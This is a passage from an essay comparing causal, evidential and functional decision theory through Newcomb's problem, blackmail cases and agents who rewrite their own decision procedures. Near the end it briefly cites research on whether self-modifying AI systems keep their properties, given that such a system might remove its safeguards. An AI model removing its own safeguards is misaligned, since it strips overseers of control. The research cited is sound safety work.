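2. If box B is full, she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only box B.
3. If box B is empty, she would also get $1,000 more by taking both.
4. She should therefore take both.

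Nozick illustrated the argument by supposing that somebody can see into box B from the other side. If this person is the agent's friend, he will hope that she takes both boxes whatever he sees, and she knows this before she chooses. A causal decision theorist finds it odd that she should act against the advice she knows a better-informed friend would give.

Arguments of this form fail when the act influences the state, which is why the student's argument that studying was pointless failed. Premise 1 is meant to rule out this mistake. Evidential and functional decision theorists accept premise 1 but object that it rules out only causal influence, and that the prediction varies with the choice in a non-causal way.

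Premises 2 and 3 depend on what "would" means. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traces the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers go by what will happen, reasoning that if they take one box, they will be millionaires, and if they take both, they won't. Two-boxers go by what would happen, reasoning that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than they will be after taking both. Lewis sets aside "backtracking" conditionals, in which we reason from an imagined act to what must have happened earlier, such as "If she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and filled the box."

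Schwarz thinks ordinary English usage supports the causal theorist. If box B is empty and we ask what would happen if the agent took only that box, the natural answer is that she would get an empty box. Following the philosopher Terry Horgan, he allows that a backtracking reading is also available when the predictor is very reliable, but he thinks the other reading remains, and is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable. He advises FDT's defenders to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent took one box, and to discuss only what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. This is good advice, but defenders lose little by following it, since they can still say that rational choice should depend on what would happen if FDT recommended an act, whatever "if I took one box" means in English.

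Schwarz also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's charge that followers of CDT imagine the agent's hand doing one thing while her decision function returns another. When he asks what would happen if a two-boxer took one box, he imagines that her decision function also returns "one box" and only the prediction is wrong. This is possible because a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong.

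### Why two-boxers are poor

In 2012, Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price gave a careful version of the argument from riches. Everyone can see that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better, and CDT commits its followers to an option they can foresee will do worse.

Two-boxers answer by asking what each person could have received. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the original problem, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

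| | Box B was full | Box B was empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average, but two-boxers did $1,000 better both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. A typical one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while a typical two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the $1,000. On this account, one-boxers are rich because they had better options, even though they took slightly less than they could have.

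Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will get rich. In Lewis's words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally, and the irrational act doesn't cause it to be there.

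Joyce's Rachel gives the same answer. In his version, a psychologist offers her $1,000. He has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he expected her to refuse the offer. Rachel explains that she is the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knows it, so she had good reason to think that the million was not in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

Her admission that she would like to be Irene's type is consistent with taking the $1,000, because her type and her choice come at different times. Her type existed when the psychologist made his prediction, so being a refuser would have caused him to deposit the million. Her choice comes afterwards and affects only whether she gets another $1,000. If she had been the refusing type, she would have had a million in the bank and $1,000 on offer, and by her own reasoning she should still have taken the $1,000.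 Her wish gives her a reason to change her type before the prediction, if she can, but no reason to refuse the money later.

According to *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rachel would most like to have the one-boxer's disposition while the predictor is deciding and then take both boxes. This would earn her $1,001,000, more than Irene gets. Only about one in a hundred people who take both boxes manage this, because the predictor is usually right. That makes it a poor plan, but Rachel's point is only that the disposition and the act are two separate things to want. Derek Parfit gave a general defence of the idea that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

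Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* uses a comparison to weaken the argument from averages. Everyone who flies first class is rich and most people who fly economy are not, but although each of us can choose which ticket to buy, nobody should conclude that buying a first-class ticket is a way to get rich. Every decision theory agrees about this example, though, and FDT's defenders can explain that a passenger's bank balance doesn't depend on a model of how she decides between tickets, whereas the contents of box B do depend on a model of how the agent decides between boxes. The example shows that a correlation between a choice and wealth is not enough to recommend the choice, which FDT's defenders already accept in the smoking lesion problem.

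### Whether the million is a prize for irrationality

FDT's defenders object to the word "irrational" in these replies. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that the predictor doesn't care how anyone reaches the decision to take one box. If one-boxing is the rational choice, she is rewarding rationality. Anyone who calls the million a prize for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is what is in dispute.

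Lewis tried to find out how serious this difficulty was. He asked whether one-boxers and two-boxers alike should accept the moral that Gibbard and Harper drew, or whether it is only part of the two-boxers' view. If, under every theory of rationality, a good enough predictor could enrich people who violate that theory, then one-boxers could not hold two-boxers' poverty against them, because the same misfortune could happen to one-boxers.

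To test this, he imagined that the predictor changes her rule. Until now she has left the million for people who choose irrationally by the causal theorist's standard. She announces that from now on she will leave it only for people who choose irrationally by the *evidential* theorist's standard, whichever choice that is. If neither choice is irrational by that standard, she will leave nothing. The agent knows that her predictions are as good as before.

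Lewis proved that this story contradicts itself. Let *x* be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *y* her probability that it is there if she takes both. By the evidential calculation, one box is worth *x* × $1,000,000 and both are worth *y* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is better when *x* − *y* is more than 0.001, and two-boxing when it is less.

- Suppose *x* − *y* is less than 0.001. One-boxing is then evidentially irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. But in that case *x* is close to 1 and *y* is close to 0, and the difference between them is far more than 0.001.
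- Suppose *x* − *y* is more than 0.001. Two-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for two-boxers. That makes *x* close to 0 and *y* close to 1, and the difference is negative.
- Suppose *x* − *y* is exactly 0.001. Neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and *x* and *y* are both 0.

If the predictor announces a large reward for a choice, that choice becomes rational according to evidential decision theory (EDT). She therefore can't knowingly reward people for violating EDT unless the reward takes them by surprise.

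When Lewis presented the argument, somebody tried to rescue the story by suggesting that an agent who is sure she will choose rationally can be almost certain that there is no million for her, so she should take both boxes and at least get her thousand. Lewis replied that an agent who is still deliberating can't already be sure what she will do. If she were sure, her probabilities conditional on the other choice would be undefined, and so would the distinction between a rational and an irrational choice in her situation.

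He concluded, with regret, that the moral is only a part of two-boxers' doctrine. It is consistent for two-boxers to hold that their poverty proves nothing and for one-boxers to hold that it proves a great deal. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales also argues that the argument from riches cannot settle whether CDT is adequate.

A functional decision theorist can adapt Lewis's proof by letting *x* and *y* be the probabilities of the million given each output of her decision function. As long as the prediction depends on that output, announcing a reward for flouting FDT makes the rewarded choice the one that FDT recommends. CDT lacks this protection because *x* and *y* are always equal in the causal calculation, where the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. One-boxing therefore stays irrational under CDT however much the predictor pays for it. This is a defect only if a theory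 of rationality ought to protect its followers from such predictors, and Lewis's proof doesn't settle whether it ought to. The replies from Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce therefore work better as a defence of two-boxing than as an attack on FDT. They explain how two-boxers could be both rational and poor, but they rely on the dominance argument to show that two-boxers are rational.

Some causal decision theorists want a closer connection between rationality and success than this. In J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, a one-boxer, asks Chloe, a two-boxer, why she isn't rich. Chloe eventually concludes that the mark of rational choice is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. Erica's million was in the box before she chose, so her choice didn't create it. This gives two-boxers their own standard of success, but one-boxers have little reason to adopt it unless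 they already judge choices by their effects.

### The evidential theorist's middle position

Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), where his main argument for one-boxing is the argument from riches. He agrees with causal decision theorists that, whatever is in the opaque box, the agent would get more by taking both, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". In his view, causal decision theorists have only an intuition that it matters how things would have gone otherwise, and they cling to it although people who ignore such questions consistently do better.

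Evidential decision theorists agree with FDT about the original Newcomb's problem, but they reject its choice when box B is transparent, and in Parfit's hitchhiker once the agent is safely in the city. EDT recommends taking only box B in the original problem because that choice is evidence that the box is full. An agent who can already see what is in the box gets no such evidence from choosing, but FDT's reason still applies, because the prediction still depends on the agent's decision procedure.

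Evidential theorists ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if their choices are rational. Followers of FDT can ask evidential theorists the same question, because in the transparent Newcomb problem followers of FDT usually get the million and followers of EDT usually don't. The obvious answer is that the FDT agents had better options, but Ahmed rejects that answer when Rachel, a causal theorist, gives it.

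Schwarz reports that Ahmed avoids this problem by saying more carefully what "foreseeably" means. A choice does foreseeably better only if it does better given the agent's evidence when she chooses. If she can see that box B is empty, she cannot foresee getting a million from either choice, and if she can see that it is full, she can foresee getting it from both. On this reading, EDT never recommends a choice that foreseeably does worse, but CDT still does in the original problem.

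Ahmed needs the same definition for a bet that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

An agent who follows EDT bets on the Red Sox if she hears that she will win, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. She also bets on them if she hears that she will lose, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. The Red Sox usually lose, so her average result is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1, a loss of 70 cents. A causal agent knows that her bet has no effect on the game and backs the Yankees, so her average result is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, a gain of 70 cents. If we counted winnings over many games, as we might over many rounds of Newcomb's problem,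 we would conclude that EDT does worse.

Ahmed replies that an agent who has heard that she will win can foresee winning more on the Red Sox. Schwarz accepts that evidential agents don't foreseeably do worse in this sense, but he asks why it is the right sense. Judging a choice by its expected payoff given the agent's evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, is judging it by EDT, so the argument from riches assumes EDT. Schwarz himself would compare people only when everything outside their control is the same, which means within a single column of the table above, but he admits that he can't justify this to someone who doesn't already share his view.

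The objection is strong, because the argument from riches gets much of its force from seeming to need no theory, only a count of the money. Evidential theorists can consistently limit the count to people with the same evidence, but then they can no longer claim that the bare statistics support them. They would be better off arguing directly that it is irrational to ignore what one can see. That would give them a reason of their own, rather than Rachel's, to reject FDT's advice in the transparent problem.

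Evidential decision theorists also agree with causal theorists about taking both boxes only when the agent is nearly certain what box B contains. Suppose that box B is opaque again, and that a witness who has looked inside says it is full. The predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to take only box B after hearing this, and her predictions are right 99% of the time. If the witness is wrong once in 10,000 reports, an evidential agent's probability that the box is full is about 0.999999 if she one-boxes and about 0.990 if she two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth about $999,999 and two-boxing about $991,200, so she one-boxes. She takes both boxes only if the witness is wrong less than about once in 99,000 reports. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she believes the witness.

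### A blackmailer who asks for one dollar

Causal and evidential decision theorists can find FDT's advice absurd without settling whether ending up richer makes a choice rational. In his review, Schwarz asks the reader to imagine having committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out. She can keep it secret by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Schwarz writes, "Of course you should pay!", but under FDT she should refuse.

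Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how people will react, so a person who would refuse might still be blackmailed. He also stipulates that the victim is rationally certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how this is relevant when she *is* being blackmailed and can only choose between losing a dollar and losing everything.

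FDT gives this advice only if the blackmailer is remarkably accurate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the calculation used for Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. When the demand was $1,000, the limit was one in a thousand. If the blackmailer is less accurate, the functional agent pays the dollar too. But Schwarz may stipulate a blackmailer who is accurate enough, and a defender of FDT then has to say that her victim should accept ruin.

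Two readers defended FDT. One, commenting on Schwarz's post, argued that an FDT agent facing a perfect predictor could never receive the threat, so it makes no sense to ask how she would fare if she did. Schwarz answered that he had meant an imperfect predictor. The other, a LessWrong user called dxu, argued that the person who seems to be facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, which the predictor considers to work out what the real victim would do, and that if she refuses, she is very probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

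If dxu means that the victim should be unsure whether she is a person or the blackmailer's model of one, the suggestion doesn't favour FDT over CDT. The model's response causes the blackmailer to send or withhold the threat, so a causal agent who took seriously enough the possibility that she was the model would also have a reason to refuse. If dxu means only that the victim should care about what happens in situations that never arise, the suggestion restates what FDT recommends, and Schwarz asks for an argument that she should care about them.

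He says that it would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would be irrational to pay, and he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict "from neutral premises". The example still lets readers judge a particular act with all the facts known, and a reader who is confident that the victim should pay has a reason to doubt any general principle that forbids it. MacAskill's Bomb case appeals to judgement in a similar way, with a painful death as the known loss.

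### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz accepts that refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin are advantageous traits. He also thinks that situations like these are common and were common in our evolutionary history, and he considers whether evolution should have favoured agents who make such choices. He answers that evolution could have produced the same behaviour by changing what agents want, without changing their decision theory.

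In his version of the twin problem, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal agent confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever her twin does. But if she cares about her twin's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. Silence is never worse than confessing and may be much better, so CDT recommends it.

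In the version with money, much less concern for the twin is enough to make a causal agent cooperate. Let *w* be the value to her of a dollar for her twin, with a dollar for herself counting as 1. If her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth (1 + *w*) × $1,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,001,000. If her twin defects, cooperating is worth *w* × $1,001,000 and defecting is worth (1 + *w*) × $1,000. Either way, cooperating is better if *w* is more than 0.001, which means she would rather her twin get $1,000 than get a dollar herself.

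Schwarz's remedy for blackmail is pride. A victim who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit does what she most wants by refusing, and someone who understands this has no reason to threaten her. The pride has to be strong, though. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, she must find submitting itself as bad as losing more than $999,999. Schwarz recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts of how such attitudes can serve the purpose of a different theory of choice.

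The resulting agents don't behave exactly like functional ones. A proud agent refuses to pay even a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting who will pay. A functional agent pays him, because refusing wouldn't prevent the threat. An agent who cares about others will often cooperate with a stranger whose reasoning is nothing like hers, where a selfish functional agent would defect. The proud or caring agent may end up with less money in these cases, but she isn't failing by her own standard, since money isn't all she wants. The proposal is limited as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares because they ask what an agent should do given her desires, whereas Schwarz describes how somebody might design an agent with different ones.

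His caring agent still takes both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem and in the transparent one, because leaving the thousand dollars behind helps no one she has reason to care about and there is no blackmailer to defy. Her new desires don't help her against Death either, when she has to decide whether to buy the coin or climb Olympus. They also don't guarantee success for the ten voters who each get $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. A vote helps nobody if another voter abstains, so ten causal agents who care about one another will all abstain if each expects someone else to.

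Schwarz is content to leave Newcomb's problem as it is, because he thinks it practically never arises in a world like ours. Parfit's hitchhiker is harder to dismiss as unrealistic because, as the online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out, the driver only has to be fairly good at reading faces. A passenger who cares only about her life and her money will not pay him, but pride and concern for others might help. If she is grateful enough to the driver, or cares enough about keeping her word, she will pay and can honestly promise to. Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he doesn't take this as evidence that its recommendations are correct.

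## Would a causal or evidential decision theorist choose to become a functional one?

An agent who expects to do better by following FDT has a reason to adopt it, even if she thinks some of its recommendations are mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT and EDT because both recommend that their followers switch to another theory. Whether CDT and EDT would recommend switching to FDT depends on when the agent can switch and what she knows by then.

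### A causal agent before and after the prediction

Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem on Friday, and that the predictor will examine her on Wednesday. The same day, someone offers to alter her so that she will take only box B. The alteration would raise her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. If the offer came on Thursday, she would pay nothing, because the predictor would already have examined her and the alteration would only make her leave $1,000 behind.

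Causal decision theorists accept that an agent who can commit herself before the prediction should do so, and Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this uncontroversial. By committing, he means turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan and so takes one box without deciding anything. Schwarz can therefore hold that nobody rationally *decides* to one-box, even though a rational agent may end up doing it.

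The smoking lesion gives a causal agent no such reason to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's work on timeless decision theory, in which she can bind herself to one-box before the prediction and not to smoke before any cancer spreads. She gladly binds herself to one-box. But, as Simon Burgess had noted, she refuses to bind herself not to smoke, because she would lose the $1,000 pleasure of smoking without lowering her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions, so two-boxers can't simply argue that one-boxing is irrational because refraining from smoking is. A causal theorist can answer that the problems differ only when she can bind herself in advance, and that once the prediction has been made, one-boxing and refraining from smoking each give up $1,000 and cause nothing good.

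On Monday, the causal agent would pay the same $979,000 for a device that forced her to take only the opaque box, a conversion to EDT, or a superstitious fear of transparent boxes, so her willingness to pay it for FDT doesn't show that she prefers FDT in particular. To find out which theory she would choose, we have to let her choose freely and give her more than one problem to prepare for.

### What she would install at seven o'clock

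Suppose that at 7 pm an agent can change her decision procedure in any way she likes. Later that evening she will play Newcomb's problem twice, each time with a different predictor and a separate pair of boxes. The early predictor scanned her at 6 pm, predicted which procedure she would adopt, and filled box B or left it empty accordingly. The late predictor will scan her at 8 pm. Both are right 99% of the time.

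At 7 pm the causal agent treats the contents of the early predictor's box B as fixed. If *p* is her probability that the box is full, it adds the same expected amount, *p* × $1,000,000, to the payoff of every rule she might install, so the table leaves that amount out.

| Rule she installs | Causal expected payoff, apart from the early box B |
|---|---|
| One-box against both predictors | $990,000 |
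| Two-box against the early one, one-box against the late one | $991,000 |
| One-box against the early one, two-box against the late one | $11,000 |
| Two-box against both predictors | $12,000 |

She installs the rule worth $991,000. FDT's defenders call the theory behind it "Son-of-CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an agent who follows it acts as if she controlled whatever is logically correlated with her choices, but only if it is also causally downstream of the moment when the original agent wrote the new rule. A predictor who makes her prediction at 9 pm but works entirely from the 6 pm scan counts as early, because nothing after the scan affects her prediction. Any agents the successor later builds keep the same cutoff.

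A functional agent takes one box in both games and expects $1,980,000. The causal agent's successor expects only $1,001,000, because the early predictor has probably foreseen the exception and left box B empty. The causal agent can work this out while she is writing the exception at 7 pm. She writes it anyway, because box B was closed an hour earlier and leaving the exception out would not change what is in it.

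Her motive for writing the exception is the extra $1,000, since plain FDT would otherwise serve her equally well from then on. The motive weakens if she doubts that anyone has scanned her. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand of an early predictor, the exception is worth $1 to her, and she would install FDT without it if writing the exception cost more. A causal agent whom nobody has yet modelled might therefore become something very close to a functional agent.

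The exception matters much more if a blackmailer may have scanned the agent. Suppose the blackmailer from Mechanical Blackmail scanned the agent at 6 pm and will start the program at 8 pm if she predicts that the agent will pay. Nothing the agent does at 7 pm affects the prediction. If the letter comes, paying will cost the agent $1,000 and refusing will cost her $1,000,000, so she installs a rule that pays. A good predictor foresees this and sends the letter. The successor can resist blackmailers who study her after the change, but not those who studied the agent before it.

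The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. A machine copies the agent at 6 pm, she and her copy can each rewrite themselves at 7 pm, and they play for money at 9 pm. Her rewriting doesn't affect her copy's, so she installs defection, which earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, and each gets $1,000, whereas two functional agents would get $1,000,000 each. If the machine instead makes the copy at 8 pm, and neither can tell which of them is the original, she installs cooperation at 7 pm because the copy will inherit whatever she installs.

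Sometimes an agent cannot change early enough for it to help. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) describes a predictor who made her prediction before the agent was born. A causal agent who can bind herself at any time in her life still takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this limit. They say that by CDT's standards, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They count this against CDT, but it also means that CDT doesn't support adopting FDT.

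### Changing without notice

In the cases so far, the agent has known which problems were coming. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her, so she would have had to change her decision theory years earlier, as a general precaution. Schwarz reports that Wolfgang Spohn recommends doing this, and describes a case in which it has bad results.

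In Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It left the opaque box empty if it predicted that she would one-box there, and put in a million dollars if it predicted that she would two-box. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. Everybody, including functional agents, should take both boxes in this game. If the demon is right 99% of the time, people who would two-box in the original problem average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000, and people who would one-box there average $11,000.

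A disposition to one-box in Newcomb's problem therefore gains $979,000 if the agent meets the original predictor in time and loses $980,000 if she meets the demon. A causal agent with only these two encounters to consider would adopt the disposition if she thought Newcomb's problem was at least about 0.1% more likely than its Revenge. Schwarz says we can't tell which is more likely without knowing more about the world.

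A reader of his blog replied that we do know more, since people often judge one another's characters and trust those who seem likely to honour that trust, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is plausible and may well persuade a causal agent to change, but only because it predicts whom she will meet. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather exclude the Revenge as unfair, because its payoffs depend on what the agent would do in some other problem. Schwarz denies that it is any less fair than the original. Even if it is unfair, a causal agent deciding what to become has to allow for every situation she might meet. MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that nobody would want to follow FDT in a world where people burn its followers at the stake.

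### An evidential agent and the things she has learned

An evidential agent already one-boxes when box B is opaque and cooperates with her twin, however long ago the prediction or the copying took place. She has reason to switch to functional decision theory when she will later learn something that changes what she wants to do. The clearest example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the $100, but she would get nothing in return for paying.

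Before the toss, an evidential agent would want to be someone who pays, because her expected payoff would be 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for someone who refuses. She would spend up to $4,950 on a way to commit herself to paying. A causal agent would spend as much, provided that Omega makes its prediction after the commitment and partly because of it. Once either agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying would only lose her $100, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both CDT and EDT as refusing. UDT recommends paying, because it ranks policies by the probabilities the agent had before the toss. A functional agent also pays if she treats learning that the coin landed tails as she treats seeing two full boxes in the transparent problem.

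In Nesov's case, the agent learns about the game only after the toss, when it is too late to commit. She can benefit only if she had already rewritten herself for general reasons. An evidential agent who could also do this at 7 pm would install the policy that was the best news given everything she knew then, and stick to it. Her policy would make exceptions for whatever she had already found out, whereas a causal agent's would make them for whatever she could no longer influence at 7 pm. If a predictor filled box B at 6 pm and the evidential agent won't look inside until 9 pm, she installs one-boxing, because installing it is excellent evidence that the predictor foresaw it. If she looked inside at 6:30 pm and saw the million, she installs a rule that takes both boxes.

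| Problem | Causal agent's successor | Evidential agent's successor | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6 pm | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 8 pm | Take only box B | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Transparent problem, scan at 6 pm, two full boxes first seen at 9 pm | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
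| Counterfactual mugging, scan at 8 pm, tails at 9 pm | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, agent learned of tails at 6:30 pm | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Some evidential agents, too, would never have a reason to bind themselves to one-boxing, however early they considered it. Meacham imagines one who has known what is in both boxes since the beginning of her life, and so has never expected one-boxing to make her richer.

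XOR Blackmail, the termite case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gives an evidential agent a reason to bind herself not to pay. The predictor sends its letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if the house has termites and she won't. Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and ten houses in each group have termites. Then 990 of the payers get the letter and pay $1,000 each, while only the ten refusers with termites get it, and they pay nothing. Termites are equally common in both groups, but an evidential agent who already holds the letter still wants to pay.

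Before the letter comes, an evidential decision theorist does not treat refusing as evidence of termites. If she puts their probability at 1%, she expects to lose $10,000 as a refuser and $10,990 as a payer, so she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. After the letter comes, she would not bind herself even for free, because she would learn from doing so that she has termites.

An evidential agent may refuse to become a functional one even when she can change early, as the smoking lesion shows. A functional agent smokes, so an evidential agent who adopts FDT knows that she will smoke. The lesion makes people love smoking, and people who love smoking may be more inclined to adopt a theory that permits it. If so, her adopting FDT is evidence that she has the lesion. Cancer is 98 percentage points more likely with the lesion than without it, and she values avoiding cancer at $1,000,000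 and smoking at $1,000. She will therefore turn FDT down if adopting it would raise her probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

In Newcomb's Soda, the experimenter assigns the sodas at random after the subject has had her chance to commit, so her commitment can't be evidence about which soda she will drink. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion may already be there whenever she considers changing her theory, so the change could be evidence that she has it. Eells's defence doesn't give her a reason to convert either. If she already knows how much she loves smoking, and adopting FDT would give her no further evidence of the lesion, then neither would smoking, and she can smoke while still following EDT. She would gain from FDT only if choosing a theory were much weaker evidence of the lesion than smoking, perhaps because she chooses before the lesion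 has begun to affect her desires.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham turns the wish to have bound oneself into a rule of choice. His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, whether or not she ever had the chance. It ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, including problems that differ only in what she has learned. Where P₀ and u₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities, and *w* is a way the world might be, the value of a strategy *S* is:

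V(*S*) = Σ P₀(*w* if *S*) × u₀(*w*)

She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. As with ordinary expected utility, the "if" can be read causally or evidentially, so the theory has two versions. Neither requires her to have made a plan or to have unusual willpower.

The successors in the table follow this rule, but with the agent's 7 pm probabilities and utilities instead of her initial ones. Cohesive decision theory in effect moves the change back to the start of the agent's life, or further. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the probabilities the agent happened to have first, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. Both versions of the theory pay in counterfactual mugging if the coin is fair and Omega's prediction results from the agent's strategy, even though nobody warned her about the game.

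Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham's proposal among the forerunners of FDT, but the two theories can disagree. If the causal version lets an agent's strategy affect only what happens after she exists, it recommends two-boxing against a predictor who filled the boxes before she was born, while FDT recommends one-boxing. The evidential version counts any correlation between strategies and the world, so it may advise against smoking if people with the lesion tend to follow different strategies from people without it.

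Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has some unattractive consequences, and he counts the evidential version's one-boxing in the transparent problem among them. The theory also tells an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar to go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to start drinking if she goes. Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should act on her current probabilities, not her initial ones. He replies that this assumes the standard theory of what is reasonable, and that his rule should be judged by whether its recommendations are intuitively correct. That reply won't persuade a reader who finds it absurd to pay Omega after seeing tails.

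### Whether a theory should recommend itself

Abram Demski, defending FDT in the comments on MacAskill's critique, argues that an agent who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would prefer FDT by the standards of both CDT and EDT "in many of the problems mentioned in the paper". He adds that an FDT agent would choose to keep FDT. The five standard problems support this limited claim. Given the choice early enough, a causal agent would pay a lot to behave as FDT recommends in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, and agents of both kinds would do so in the transparent problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. The exception is the smoking lesion, where a causal agent has no reason to change and an evidential agent may have a reason not to.

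The premise that causal and evidential agents would choose FDT therefore holds for many single problems, but they would not adopt FDT as their permanent theory. A causal agent who could rewrite herself freely would keep an exception for predictions already made, and an evidential agent would keep one for facts already learned. Both exceptions matter, because standard discussions of Newcomb's problem begin after the prediction, and the disputed choice in the transparent problem comes after the agent has seen the money. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that neither CDT nor EDT always recommends itself.

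This isn't always a fault in a theory. Meacham, who takes the question of self-recommendation from Brian Skyrms, describes three harmless cases. An agent may know that a coin landed heads but that she will forget this before she can bet, so she would rather follow a rule of always betting on heads than decide sensibly after forgetting. She may care about everyone's happiness now but expect to care only about money later, and prefer a rule that serves her present aims. Or, like the alcoholic, she may doubt that she will do what her theory recommends. Meacham so considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep their present desires, and follow their theory almost without fail.

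Even then, CDT and EDT sometimes fail to recommend themselves, and this can happen without a predictor. In Satan's Apple, a case from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes. The first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Accepting or refusing any single piece doesn't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so if she follows either theory and regards her choices as independent, she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have done much better by following a rule to take the first hundred pieces and then stop.

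Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's theory is fine and that she is unlucky to have no way of binding herself. Causal and evidential theorists could say the same about the transparent problem and the hitchhiker. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself is in a different situation, with extra options, and that her success there doesn't excuse the theory's results when she can't. Omniscience would be useful too, he says, but we don't ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient. His objection has force when, as in Satan's Apple, some other rule would have avoided disaster without any binding. It has less force against someone who denies that two-boxing is a bad result. Eve also has good reason to install the hundred-piece rule, though it is clearly not the correct theory of rational choice. An agent's wish to replace her theory is at most evidence that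 the theory is flawed, and doesn't show that the replacement is correct.

A theory's recommendation of itself is even weaker evidence, as we saw with the causal agent who was too proud to change her thinking for any sum of money. Someone who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically will choose "Keep this rule" over "Replace this rule", but that doesn't make the rule a better guide to choosing a career.

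Stability may be worth having for other reasons. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, because an AI system might use that ability to remove its safeguards. He calls this persistence "tiling" and sketches results for several versions of UDT. A designer has good reason to care whether the system she builds will keep its decision theory, but a system could also keep a mistaken theory.

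## What it means for an agent to do better

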